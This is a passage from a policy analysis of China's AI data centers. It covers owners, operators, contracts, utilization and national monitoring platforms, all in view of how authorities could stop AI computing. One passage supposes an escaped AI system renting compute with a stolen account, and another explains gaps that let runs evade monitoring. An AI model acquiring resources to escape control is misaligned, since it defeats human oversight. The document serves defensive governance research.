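| Wuhu | Huawei and the carriers | The same companies or their contractors | Huawei, the carriers and their tenants |
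| Qingyang | China Telecom, China Energy Engineering, Chindata and others | The building owners or their contractors | Carriers, Kingsoft Cloud and operators of Enflame-based machines |
| Horinger and the rest of Hohhot | Huawei, the carriers and others | The building owners or their contractors | Huawei, the carriers, Volcano Engine and Paratera |

In Wuhu, a city in Anhui province, a local state company runs the scheduling platform, while Huawei and the carriers invest in the data centers. A customer can therefore buy computing through a city-owned company and have the job run on someone else's servers. The platform company would have no obvious way to stop a job bought directly from Huawei or a carrier. China Telecom is in a similar position with the clusters connected to Xirang.

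Huawei's data center in Wuhu is very large. Cottier and Bye (2026) searched the major hubs for AI data centers on behalf of the research group Epoch AI. Their paper, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, identifies only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger site. These were the Wuhu site and one in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that belongs to the data-center company VNET. None of the three belongs to a carrier.

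Qingyang has a wider mix of owners. Work began there on ten projects in February 2023, including sites for the state-owned builder China Energy Engineering, the data-center company Chindata and China Telecom, according to Huanqiu's *“东数西算”产业园加速建设* (2023). The private company Kingsoft Cloud has since connected its scheduling platform to a data center in the park, and China Mobile has a branch in the city. At another center, machines with chips from the Chinese company Enflame processed billions of image requests for the photo app Meitu over the 2026 New Year holiday.

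A management committee runs the industrial park and talks to companies that want to rent cabinets or build data centers. It would probably be the quickest source of a list of tenants and their contacts. But the committee doesn't manage the servers, so it would still have to pass an order on to each operator.

Qingyang has also grown more slowly than planned. The 2023 plan called for 300,000 new standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each by the end of 2025, but the park had built only 102,000 by April 2026. Those racks could supply about 255 megawatts, while the official total of 142 EFLOPS would need about 300 megawatts at the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's chips in Horinger. The official total may therefore include some machines not yet installed, or count calculations at a lower precision than 16 bits.

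Even with that uncertainty, a general shutdown in Qingyang would affect users far outside Gansu. CCTV News reports that the cluster processes more than a quarter of the tokens (the small units of text that AI models read and write) for China's independent large models. CCTV News later reported that another data center there, with more than 12,000 racks, was about to open.

Hohhot, which includes the Horinger cluster, has both carrier campuses and large private sites. Lian lists groups of more than 10,000 AI chips belonging to Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and to Paratera, which sells computing time. The city also has a Huawei campus and a group of Enflame chips. CCTV News counts 26 computing centers under construction in the Horinger New Area.

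Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus is a rare independent check on one operator. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building, then estimated how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the servers could use. They excluded the north zone because it had too little cooling for dense AI servers. That left four apparently complete buildings that could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

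Images also showed signs that the buildings were in use. One showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower, and others had colored traces that indicated moving fans. Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of their computing equipment at about 170 megawatts, after allowing for a reported rack occupancy of 76% in the area.

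Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips by assuming that Huawei installed them about four months after sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 80 EFLOPS, or 3% of the national total in September.

In June 2026, before its third building opened, Huawei's campus had the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s, roughly a third of the AI computing that Hohhot reported at the time. Epoch AI identifies Huawei as the owner of the chips, so Huawei alone could probably stop much of the city's AI computing through its own administrators.

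Horinger may therefore be easier to shut down than Qingyang, even though Huawei isn't state-owned, because an official would have one main company to call about the Huawei campus and more to call in Qingyang. Satellite images would help confirm that a large building had gone idle, since its fans would slow or stop. They can't show whose jobs are running inside, and Cottier and Bye expect the campus to serve varied customers.

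### The contract chain behind a rented data hall

Renting out data halls divides control further. Typically, a private builder such as Range Intelligent owns the data center and runs its power and cooling. A carrier rents space and resells it with bandwidth. An internet company such as ByteDance then runs its own servers there.

Range's filings support the main parts of this arrangement. Three individuals control the company. Its glossary defines the data-center business as renting out space and related services for customers' servers, and counts a cabinet as occupied once the customer's equipment is installed and has started using power and the network. In a verification opinion (*核查意见*) for the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, the investment bank China International Capital Corporation (2026) lists telecom operators and large internet companies among the customers of a Range subsidiary, Guangdong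 Runhui. That description doesn't name the customers, so ByteDance serves here only as an example of the company at the end of the chain.

A customer identified only as "internet customer A" rented an entire data center in Beijing's Fangshan district in advance, according to a disclosure printed in the securities newspaper 中国证券报 (2026). The contract runs from January 2021 to the end of 2030. The owner delivers cabinets in batches, and the customer installs servers as its business requires. The disclosure says Range uses the same build-and-wholesale model.

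Rent in Fangshan is 288 yuan per ampere per month, including tax. An ampere is a unit of electric current, so the landlord charges for electrical capacity rather than for computing. The landlord can therefore tell from its meters how busy a hall is, but not what the servers are doing.

The customer there deals directly with the building's owner. When a carrier is between them, the builder may have a contract only with the carrier and no emergency contact at the internet company. A stop order sent to the builder would then have to go through the carrier before it reached anyone who could stop an individual job.

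The carrier's powers depend on whether it owns the building. The table compares a hall in a building the carrier owns with one the carrier rents from a private builder and resells. In both cases, the customer owns the servers and hasn't hired the carrier to manage them.

| Control | Hall in the carrier's building | Hall the carrier rents and sells on |
|---|---|---|
| Network port | Carrier, for links it supplies | Carrier, for links it supplies |
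| Door | Carrier's site staff | Builder's site staff, at the carrier's request |
| Power feed | Carrier's electricians | Builder's electricians, at the carrier's request |
| Servers' remote power controls | Customer | Customer |
| Administrator account | Customer | Customer |
| Job | Customer | Customer |

Closing the network port is the quickest step for the carrier because its own staff can do it remotely. It would stop a model from answering users through that link, but a training job whose data is already on site could continue. The customer may also have a second link from another carrier.

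The carrier has a different kind of leverage because it controls who enters the hall. Guards can keep the customer's technicians out, or let officials in, without affecting the servers. Keeping technicians out for several months could prevent repairs and new installations, but the administrators don't need to enter the hall and may be in another city.

Cutting power at the breakers would do less collateral damage in a single-tenant hall than in a shared one, but it would still stop all of that tenant's work there. If the carrier doesn't own the building, the builder's electricians would also need a reason to follow the carrier's instruction. Some contracts may provide for this in an emergency, while others may expose the builder to a claim for damages if it complies.

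After a power cut, the customer, an internet company, would still have its passwords and saved copies of the model. The authorities would have to deal with the company itself to keep it from restarting the job elsewhere.

The state can invest in a private landlord without gaining control of it. In mid-2026 twelve outside investors, including state-owned funds and financial companies owned by the central government, held 42.56% of Guangdong Runhui. Range wanted to buy their stakes with convertible bonds. According to China International Capital Corporation, the investors had appointed no directors, supervisors or senior managers.

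Those investors did have power over the company's long-term decisions. Together they held more than a third of the shares, enough to block mergers, large loans or changes to the company's charter. They could also vote on whether to end a line of business. A shareholder vote could eventually close a data center, but it would be poorly suited to stopping a training run within hours.

### How much more the carriers house than run

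Like China Telecom, the other two carriers have far more data-center space than their own AI chips need. China Unicom's roughly 1.15 million cabinets could supply about 2.9 gigawatts at the standard 2.5 kilowatts each. Its 45 EFLOPS of AI computing would need only about 225 megawatts, or 8% of that, even at the generous estimate of 5 kilowatts per PFLOPS used for China Telecom.

China Unicom also has a larger share of the country's cabinets than of its AI computing. China had more than 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT, and China Unicom's cabinets were equivalent to about 8% of them. Its share of AI computing was less than 3%. Many of its cabinets contain ordinary servers, including its own, and about a quarter were not in use in mid-2026. The rest of the difference is space that it can rent to others.

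The gap is larger for China Mobile, which has 7 gigawatts of contracted AI data centers. By the same allowance, its 112.7 EFLOPS of AI computing would need about 560 megawatts. This comparison is less exact than the one for China Unicom because contracted sites may not be finished, and China Mobile will probably put some of its own future chips in them.

At 5 kilowatts per PFLOPS, 7 gigawatts would power about 1,400 EFLOPS, more than half of China's total in September. If tenants install most of the machines, China Mobile will be able to cut power to far more AI computing than it can stop through its own software.

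## How local-government computing centers are financed, built and run

Local governments often pay for AI chips, so they have a more direct stake in them than the planners who designate hubs. Typically, a city sets a target, a company it owns borrows the money, a contractor builds the center and a supplier such as Huawei delivers the servers. Another firm may then run the machines for customers.

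China had more than 500 intelligent computing centers in use in June 2026, and nearly 400 more were planned or under construction, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). Local governments own only some of them. Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, puts the carriers' share of the computing-center market at 28%, public cloud companies' at 25% and specialist service providers' at 22%. If local state companies make up the rest, they have about a quarter. These shares include ordinary data centers, so they aren't comparable with the carriers' 7% to 10% share of AI computing.

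### From a city's plan to a finished center

According to a count cited by Huxiu, 119 cities name AI as a field to develop in their latest five-year plans. Shenzhen's computing plan for 2024 and 2025 set a target of 25 EFLOPS of AI computing. Much smaller places have also planned centers, including Dong'e, a county in Shandong province, whose center was to cost 1.5 billion yuan (about $220 million).

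Local governments measure these projects by money invested, racks and PFLOPS installed. Companies that use computing care more about card-hours (one AI chip for one hour) and the cost of running a model. An official can therefore meet a target by opening a center that few companies want to use.

The local state company has to raise the money, though local governments often subsidize construction, according to *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), another article on Huxiu. Guo finds that even clusters of about 10,000 chips usually take six to eight years to pay for themselves, with a very high risk of losses in the first two or three years.

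That is a long time for AI equipment. New generations of chips now arrive about every 12 months, and *警惕算力泡沫* warns that hardware could lose its value within two years. According to Guo, however, the market valued some high-end chips at 70% of their original price after five years. The danger is greatest for a city that bought an unpopular brand, because it may have to replace the chips before recovering their cost.

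Contractors build the centers, and the owner may also hire consultants to supervise them. For example, a local state-owned company in Shenzhen's Longgang district sought consultants to manage two storage expansions for its AI platform, totaling 28.5 petabytes. The consultants would coordinate the contractors and check quality, progress and safety. An owner that relies this heavily on outsiders may know little about how its system works.

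The central government has tried to stop the weakest projects. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which summarizes a 2025 Reuters investigation, reports more than 100 cancellations in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The NDRC also banned small computing projects funded by local authorities and began checking whether new centers had purchase contracts and would meet minimum utilization levels.

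### Who works the night shift

Longgang's urban investment group has built 7,200 PFLOPS of computing capacity, according to a brief for its consultants. The district's tenders for the cluster in Gui'an and for new servers in Shenzhen describe in unusual detail who would run such machines.

| | Gui'an cluster | Shenzhen servers |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 128 AI servers and 40 ordinary ones | 10 AI servers with Chinese chips and 30 other servers |
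| Contractor's team | At least 18 people | At least 8 people |
| Night cover | Three contractor's engineers on site | Contractor's 24-hour monitoring and service desk |
| Who directs the team | Longgang's local state company | The same company or its final customer |
| Time limit for the worst faults | Respond within 5 minutes | Restore service within 2 hours |

In Gui'an, the local state company pays for the service, but the contractor's engineers would be on site with the servers day and night. Nine of them would work in three daily shifts of three. The rest of the team includes a project manager, five more senior specialists and three engineers who work at customers' offices.

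Those engineers would have most of the access needed to stop the cluster. They switch on servers for new customers, install operating systems and set up the network that connects the management controllers. They also open and close customers' accounts. Administrators reach the servers through a secure gateway, where the contractor assigns roles and permissions. The gateway records administrators' screens so the owner can check who made a mistake.

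The local state company still decides how much access the contractor gets. The five-minute limit starts only after the company has notified the contractor's designated contact and granted the necessary management rights. If a stop order arrived at night, engineers who already had those rights could probably act within minutes. Otherwise, they would have to wait until someone in Shenzhen could be reached to approve their access.

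Customers also have some control. Those who rent whole servers receive operating-system accounts, so they can start and stop their own programs. The contractor also offers to copy customers' data inside the data center onto their own storage devices, so a customer who expected a shutdown could take a saved model elsewhere.

The tender does not cover operation of the building, a data center in Gui'an that the owner will designate. The firm running the power and cooling may therefore have no direct contract with the engineers on the night shift, and the Longgang company might need to contact both to cut power to the servers at the breakers.

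The cluster is large enough to matter in a shutdown. The tender includes a spare server with eight chips, each rated at 4.5 PFLOPS or more at 16-bit precision. If the other 128 servers match it, the cluster has 1,024 chips and a peak of about 4.6 EFLOPS. At 40% of that speed, it would reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about six days. Chip makers sometimes double their peak figures by assuming that a chip can skip half the calculations. If the tender's figure is doubled in this way, reaching the limit would take nearly two weeks.

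The Shenzhen servers are for government computing, and the supplier's team would take instructions from the Longgang company or its final customer. The contract requires 99% availability, which allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month. But the supplier owes no penalty when policy, law or the agreement requires a suspension, so a valid stop order would not put it in breach of contract.

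The supplier would find it harder to stop the service on its own, because before any major change it must analyze the effects, submit a plan and get approval. These rules protect users from careless maintenance, but without a clear exception for emergencies, an engineer who noticed something dangerous might hesitate to act.

Some governments buy computing without owning the servers. In 2026 the Guangxi regional government's information center sought at least 354 PFLOPS of computing power for its government cloud, along with storage and management software, for up to 41.94 million yuan (about $6 million). As a customer, it could stop its own jobs or end the contract, but the supplier would normally keep the machines and could offer them to someone else.

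### Huawei's part in daily operation

Shenzhen has a much larger cluster that depends heavily on Huawei. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* describes about 14,000 Ascend 910C chips with a combined peak of 14,000 PFLOPS. The city opened a 3,000-PFLOPS first phase in 2025 and added the other 11,000 PFLOPS in March 2026. Huawei supplied the chips and the platform that manages and monitors them. Huawei and other Chinese companies supplied the servers, network and power equipment.

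DIGITIMES Asia doesn't name the company that operates the cluster. Even if a city-owned company runs it, that company probably needs Huawei's help often. About 0.3 in every 1,000 computing devices failed each day in the first phase, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026). At that rate, about four of 14,000 chips would fail each day. Local staff can replace a broken part, but fixing a fault in the chips' software or the links between them may require an engineer from the manufacturer.

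Suppliers can also affect how much a center is used. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) describes a center whose staff didn't know the chips' software libraries well. Utilization stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers tuned the system on site, then rose above 80%. The newspaper advises local state companies to bring in professional operators or have leading manufacturers manage their centers.

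If many cities took that advice, administrator rights would move from local companies to a few large suppliers. This might make a shutdown easier to organize, because a ministry that wanted to stop dozens of city-owned Ascend clusters could call Huawei, much as it could for Huawei's own campus in Horinger. The cities would still own the machines, but the ministry would depend on a private company to stop them precisely.

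### How much of the computing is idle

Many local centers have few customers, but the best-known national figures on usage probably leave out many machines, perhaps including those that large technology companies keep for their own use. CAICT estimated that users took up 36.8% of the AI computing on offer in 2025, or 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion card-hours. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours. Even if each chip were as fast as an Nvidia H100, together they would provide little more than half of the 788 EFLOPS that China had in mid-2025.

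A second common figure is that China's AI chips run at less than 30% of capacity. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, whose calculation appears in *警惕算力泡沫*, multiplies the average share of time that chips are loaded (about half) by their average efficiency when loaded (about 60%). A center at 30% could therefore be running jobs for 12 hours a day.

The industry uses "utilization" in at least five senses, according to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), also on Huxiu. A low figure would have different implications for a shutdown under each sense.

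| Measure | What a low figure means | What a shutdown would require |
|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | Racks are empty | Keeping new servers out |
| Power-on rate | Installed servers are off | Keeping them off |
| Chip utilization | Chips are waiting or lightly loaded | Ending any jobs and preventing new ones |
| Effective training utilization | Training loses time to communication, faults and saving copies | The same steps as in any busy cluster |
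| Commercial utilization | Little of the computing earns money | Finding unpaid and internal jobs as well |

A busy training cluster can still do far fewer calculations than it could in theory. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) describes 40% to 50% of the theoretical maximum as fairly excellent. Mistaking that figure for the share of machines in use would make a fully occupied center look half free.

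Local state-owned centers seem to be short of customers. Guo puts most state-owned and western centers of about 1,000 chips at 25% to 45% utilization, while the leading centers of that size reach 60% to 85%. One western center had equipment in less than half its racks and used less than 30% of the capacity of its installed servers, yet cost more than 30 million yuan (about $4.3 million) a year to run. Huxiu describes a western computing park that used less than half its capacity over a year and had filled less than 20% of the racks in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips.

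Other local centers are almost fully booked. In Shenzhen, customers have booked 92% of the 14,000-PFLOPS cluster, and about 50 institutions have signed up for the new phase, according to Digital Today. DIGITIMES Asia calls the 92% a utilization rate, but booked chips may still be idle. The city also supports demand with 500 million yuan in vouchers for training AI models, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

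Computing centers can find users outside rich coastal cities. CAICT reports utilization above 80% both at a center in Ningbo, on the east coast, and at one in Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei. The Lichuan center passed 80% within three months of offering models from the AI companies DeepSeek and iFlytek, which local tourism, schools and government offices could use without training their own.

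Guo finds that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more demand than they can meet, while most with less popular brands are idle. China is short of the chips that customers want. Huxiu estimates that the country's main advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand exceeds 4.2 million, a shortfall of about 40%. To reduce AI activity quickly, a government would have to concentrate on the busy Nvidia and Ascend clusters, even if the idle centers had a large total capacity on paper.

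### Stopping a center with mixed chips

Chips from different makers are hard to manage together because each maker has its own drivers, programming tools and monitoring software. Programs for Nvidia chips usually rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A center with both kinds of chip may have to run them as separate pools. According to Tom's Hardware, the two cannot be combined in a single seamless cloud.

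CAICT is more optimistic and describes software that can manage several makers' chips from one place. In one of its examples, a China Mobile center in Shandong uses software from the equipment maker ZTE to manage 304 chips of one model together with 720 of an older one. Both models come from the same chip maker, though, which makes the task easier. A center that bought whatever several suppliers could deliver may have no such common system.

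Without a single system for managing all the computing pools, an administrator may need to search several consoles to find all of a customer's jobs. Canceling a job in one pool could leave a related program running in another. If the city uses a different contractor for each brand of hardware, the administrator may also have to contact engineers from several companies.

Mixed chips matter much less for turning everything off. Management controllers from different makers generally accept similar power commands, and electrical breakers work the same way whatever is in the racks. The Gui'an cluster has 17 network switches dedicated to its management controllers, so an administrator with the right access could power down the servers without using the AI software.

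They can also make it harder for a customer to get around a stop order. A job written for Ascend chips may need weeks of work before it runs well on another brand, so the customer may not be able to move it right away to idle machines from a less popular maker. An idle center with the same chips and software could take over the job much faster.

### Why owners want the machines on

By the time a center opens, the local state company has spent most of the money for it. Switching off the servers would save electricity, but the company would still have the loans, depreciation and some staff costs. *警惕算力泡沫* puts the break-even point for many small western operators at about 70% utilization. A center at 30% would need to more than double its business to break even, so its managers may be reluctant to turn customers away or ask them many questions about their work.

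Contracts can add to that pressure. The company supplying servers to Shenzhen's Longgang district must report lightly loaded machines, help set up a system to assess each government department's usage, and press departments below target to improve. These terms are a sensible way to avoid wasting public money. During a long shutdown, though, someone would have to suspend the targets. Otherwise, the same people would be responsible for both keeping the machines off and getting departments to use them.

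Financial trouble could also make an owner more willing to obey a shutdown order. A center with few customers has less income to lose from a temporary shutdown than Shenzhen's nearly full cluster. If the state covered a struggling owner's debts, the owner might welcome an order to close. Without compensation, the owner would have a strong reason to reopen early or sell the chips.

Authorities would not need to shut down an idle center immediately, but they would have to make sure it stayed idle. In Gui'an, the contractor powers on servers for new customers as part of its routine work. The local state company would see the new activity in its usage reports, but a ministry would learn of it only if someone passed the information on.

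Small centers are also hard to monitor from outside. A thousand chips in 125 eight-chip servers would draw about 1.25 megawatts, far less than the Horinger buildings that Epoch AI studied from satellite images. The site's electricity meter would be more useful than satellite images, since power use would rise when the servers started running again. For a long shutdown, inspectors could lock the breakers and visit occasionally to check that nobody had reconnected or removed the machines.

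### Could a mayor close a center with a phone call?

A mayor could probably have a computing center shut down with a phone call if the city owns both the servers and the building. The city controls the company that owns them and normally has a say in who runs it. The company's managers have good career reasons to obey, even if the center loses money. They can instruct the contractor, whose engineers may be on site all night and face no penalty for a suspension that policy or law requires.

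At a center staffed like Gui'an, the mayor would phone the company's head, who would phone the manager responsible for the cluster, who would phone the engineers on duty. If everyone answered and the engineers had the necessary access, the servers could be off within an hour. A phone call would be less effective at a center with no night staff, or where only the supplier had the passwords.

The call would also reach only part of the computing in the city. Shanghai has more than 120,000 PFLOPS of AI computing, and the city's own platform manages nearly 20,000 of that, or about a sixth, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026). The city doesn't own all of those machines, since the carriers, Alibaba, Baidu and others have connected clusters to the platform. In Wuhu, too, a city-owned company sells computing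 that runs on other companies' servers.

A city's machines may also be far away. When CAICT described the platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, it had 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centers, including 524 PFLOPS outside the city. Longgang, which already has its cluster in Gui'an, asked consultants to study a joint computing site with Kashgar, in the far west of Xinjiang. The Longgang company can tell its contractor to shut down the Gui'an servers, but it has no obvious control over the building's power. A local official in Guizhou may be able to reach the building's operator quickly but may not know who has the passwords.

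A mayor would also have local reasons to delay. Closing a center could disrupt the schools, hospitals and companies that the city had persuaded to use it, and leave the local state company unable to repay its loans. A mayor would probably still close the center at once if the building were on fire, but would find the decision harder if the reason were an uncertain warning about an AI model in someone else's account, particularly if neighboring cities kept their own centers open.

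## What the national monitoring and scheduling platforms can see and command

A ministry that wanted to stop computing in dozens of cities might turn to the national platforms, because contacting every mayor would be difficult. Chinese officials usually describe these platforms as systems for "monitoring and scheduling" computing. Monitoring how much computing a center has, sending jobs to it, and stopping jobs already running there are separate powers, and a platform can have one without the others. By spring 2026 the largest national platform could monitor almost three-quarters of China's AI computing. There is much less evidence that any national platform can stop a job in someone else's data center.

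Official language tends not to distinguish between these powers. In explaining its 2025 interconnection plan, MIIT describes computing that users can query, communicate with and call on. Calling on a machine means getting it to accept work, but the caller may have no control over the machine's other work.

### The main platforms and who runs them

Several public bodies and companies are building platforms at the same time, and the same machines can appear on more than one.

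| Platform | Who runs or promotes it | What it collects | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| National monitoring and scheduling test platform | Peng Cheng Lab | Location, load and utilization of AI computing | 1,370 EFLOPS in spring 2026 |
| China Computing Platform | MIIT | Facility records, increasingly by automatic collection | All 31 mainland provinces and regions by the end of 2026 (goal) |
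| National computing internet service platform | MIIT | Identity codes and status of "public" computing | Over 100 EFLOPS |
| National supercomputing internet | A consortium; the computer maker Sugon runs the core node in Zhengzhou | Capacity and jobs at member centers | More than 30 centers |
| Shanghai's two platforms | City data bureau and communications administration | Type and amount of suppliers' computing | Nearly 20 EFLOPS on the city's own platform |
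| Xirang | China Telecom | Its own clusters and those of connected companies | Over 118.8 EFLOPS |

Peng Cheng Lab's platform has the widest reported coverage. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a screen at the lab in Shenzhen that shows real-time data on computing across the country. Deng Qing, a director at the lab, calls the monitoring system the network's "eyes" and a prerequisite for efficient scheduling. The system covers the ten data-center clusters in the hubs and some places outside them. According to CGTN (2026), the platform had connected 1,370 of China's 1,880 EFLOPS of computing power, or nearly three-quarters.

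The hubs contained more than 80% of the country's AI computing, or at least 1,500 EFLOPS, so even inside the hubs at least 130 EFLOPS was not connected. The real figure must be higher, because some of the connected machines are outside the hubs.

The platform also has to grow quickly to keep its share. China added about 300 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2026, so Peng Cheng Lab would have had to connect nearly 220 EFLOPS that quarter to stay at 72%. A Xinhua feature in 贵阳日报 (2026) put the share at about 70% in July.

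MIIT is building its own monitoring system. In January 2026 it told all 31 provinces and regions and major computing companies to automate their reporting by the end of the year, according to CCTV News. They are joining in two batches and reporting through the China Computing Platform, which MIIT previously used for surveys that companies filled in themselves. MIIT's notice also calls for data quality checks.

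The earlier surveys left out small sites. In *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), Shanghai's economy and information technology commission told companies to register every center with more than 100 standard racks. A hundred such racks supply 250 kilowatts, enough for about 25 eight-chip H100 servers. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those 200 chips would take about five months to reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Unless the automated system has a lower threshold, a center too small to have to register could carry out a training run that the treaty would ban.

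MIIT's other platform is meant to help customers find and buy computing. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), the action plan for interconnecting computing, calls for one national platform with regional and industry platforms below it. The national platform assigns identity codes to computing resources, monitors them and publishes market information. MIIT wants the leading computing companies connected by the end of 2026, and nearly all "public" computing in the country connected under common standards by 2028.

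The plan doesn't define "public" computing, but the term probably means computing that state-owned or private suppliers offer to outside customers. If so, an AI company could leave a cluster it uses only for its own models unconnected, and MIIT could still reach its 2028 goal.

The supercomputing internet began with scientific computing and now also runs AI work. Its consortium has more than 200 members, and its platform supplied about ten billion core-hours (one processor core for one hour) in 2024, according to the news site 环球网. The Zhengzhou node has tens of thousands of Chinese accelerator chips and connects to the national scheduling system. A Sugon vice-president told Xinhua that scheduling across centers had raised the network's utilization from under 50% to full load.

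The carriers also have their own platforms: China Telecom's Xirang, China Mobile's "computing network brain" and China Unicom's Xingluo. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes Xirang and China Mobile's system as ways to manage other owners' idle machines as well as the carriers' own.

These platforms don't yet form one network. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) describes existing networks as "strips" that follow industries and "blocks" that follow regions, and says users still struggle to find computing capacity and move work to it. To use the platforms for a shutdown, a ministry would first need to know which ones reached a given center.

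### Totals, customers and jobs

A regional total is of little use for a narrow stop order. Officials would need to know which customer was using which machines, and ideally what for.

The national surveys mostly recorded facilities. The topics in Shanghai's notice for a 2025 national survey include investment, construction and operation, rack occupancy, chip numbers, the share of Chinese chips and energy efficiency. These data would help officials find large sites and estimate their capacity. Accounts of the Peng Cheng Lab platform also focus on how much computing each region has and how busy it is.

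Some cities ask for far more. Xiamen's scheduling platform has published the format in which computing centers must send it data, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025). Each center reports the brand, model, peak speed and server of every AI chip. It also reports each customer's name, organization code and industry, and how much computing the customer used that day on Chinese and on Nvidia chips.

For each customer, the center supplies 24 hourly readings of chip, memory, storage and network use. Customers' contracts, including dates, prices and copies of the files, go to the platform through a separate channel. An official in Xiamen could therefore identify the customers at a connected center and see which had used their chips heavily throughout the night.

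The official would know much less about what those customers were doing. Each contract carries one of 13 codes for the purpose of the computing, such as transport, healthcare, farming or tourism, but none is for training a general AI model. Steady use of many chips for weeks would suggest a training run, while a chatbot's load would probably fall at night. But these patterns can mislead, and a customer on the list may be a reseller with its own customers.

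Xiamen's data also arrive too late for a fast response, because centers report customers' hourly readings once a day. The platform does receive a current utilization figure for each center, but this is the share of capacity that customers have rented, whether or not the chips are in use.

A draft standard from Guangxi, *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), would go further by having monitoring platforms record the type, priority and running time of jobs, and read the load on AI chips at least once a minute. The draft carries little weight, since it comes from a business federation and its cover still has the English title of a standard for clinical examinations, but it is evidence that some people in the industry want to monitor individual jobs.

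The draft allows software agents on a center's own equipment to collect detailed data from inside the servers. For third parties' machines, it prefers methods that don't interfere with the machines' work, such as querying the owner's software or analyzing network traffic. This limits monitoring because those methods depend more on what the owner chooses to reveal.

Companies may object to more detailed monitoring that requires them to send a city office their contracts and hourly activity, since this information could help a competitor guess when a new model was nearly ready. A center that feared losing customers might connect only some of its machines, and officials would then lack data on the rest.

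### One job from request to payment

Hubei's provincial platform lets customers submit AI training jobs directly, according to CAICT. They can set it to prioritize a low price, a fast result, security, short network delays or renewable power.

The platform then looks for a center with suitable chips. Identity codes help because they record each resource's owner, location and type. Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, told the securities newspaper 中国证券报 that matching work to computing is a very complex optimization problem because different stages of a job can need different chips and storage. People still do some of the matching. At a data center near Chengdu, Xinhua's reporters watched staff find computing for a company with an urgent training job.

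The startup then signs a contract with either the center or the platform, which acts as a reseller in the second case. In Sichuan, for example, customers can order from a special section of China Mobile's cloud marketplace. Once the order is complete, the platform sends the center's software a request to open an account and reserve the chips. The startup's data move to the center, and the center's own scheduler starts the job.

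While the job runs, the center counts card-hours. A full two weeks on 256 chips comes to 86,016 card-hours. Either the center or the platform bills the startup, and the two settle any commission between themselves.

The table shows what would happen if someone blocked the process at each stage. Contracts and software vary, so these are the likely effects.

| Stage | Who acts | Effect of a block |
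|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer and platform | The customer cannot order here but may try another supplier |
| Match | Platform | The job waits without chips |
| Contract | Customer and supplier | No new access; earlier contracts continue |
| Placement | Center's software, at the platform's request | The job doesn't start at that center |
| Metering | Center | The platform loses sight of the job, but the chips keep running |
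| Payment | Customer and supplier | The supplier may suspend the account after a delay |

A platform has the most influence before a job is assigned to a computing center. After that, the job runs on the center's servers under the center's scheduler and may no longer need the platform. If the platform's website went offline, customers would have trouble ordering more computing, but a startup's training run already under way could finish.

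### What refusing new jobs would do

If a platform refused service, customers without their own machines would be hurt most. Shenzhen's platform has more than 130 pools of computing around the country, with a combined AI capacity of over 17 EFLOPS. CAICT describes a startup that used it to train a large model on machines in Guizhou. If the platform had turned the startup away, the startup would have had to find a remote data center and negotiate with it on its own.

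It would also affect work that regularly needs new machines. A company that trains many small models could finish its current jobs but not start new ones. A chatbot on fixed servers could stay online, but its owner couldn't add capacity through the platform when more users arrived. Users of the supercomputing internet work with about three centers at a time on average, so a project that no single center could complete might be disrupted if the shared platform rejected its jobs.

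Large training runs would be harder to affect. A customer with a six-month lease on whole servers can start job after job without further approval from the platform. When a chip fails, the customer's software can restart the run from a saved copy on a spare server in the same lease. If the platform manages the restart, refusing it might stop the run at the next serious fault, but nobody could predict when that would happen.

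Customers can also bypass the platforms. Fang Lei, a cloud executive, told 中国证券报 that customers themselves should combine computing from different suppliers, because they care most about cost. An AI company could buy chips from two cloud companies and link them with a fast private line. To cut off such a customer, officials would need every supplier to refuse it.

Refusals could be more useful after a shutdown than during one, because the owner of a dangerous job might try to restart it from a saved copy in another province. A shared list of blocked customers could make this harder. Xiamen already collects the national organization code of every corporate customer, so checking companies against the list would be simple. A blocked customer could still order through a subsidiary or a reseller.

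An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might use a stolen account to rent computing in the same way. Blocking the account on all the platforms would at least cut off some easy ways to get more machines. But the platforms' operators would have to coordinate within minutes, and private suppliers outside the platforms would need the same warning.

### Whether a platform can stop a running job

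The best evidence of remote control over another company's machines comes from Sichuan. CAICT describes how the provincial platform connected to China Mobile's computing resources there in two steps. For "shallow" access, China Mobile gave its machines identity codes and installed a gateway so that the platform could monitor them. "Deep" access also let the platform use some of China Mobile's management functions, including opening resources and canceling subscriptions.

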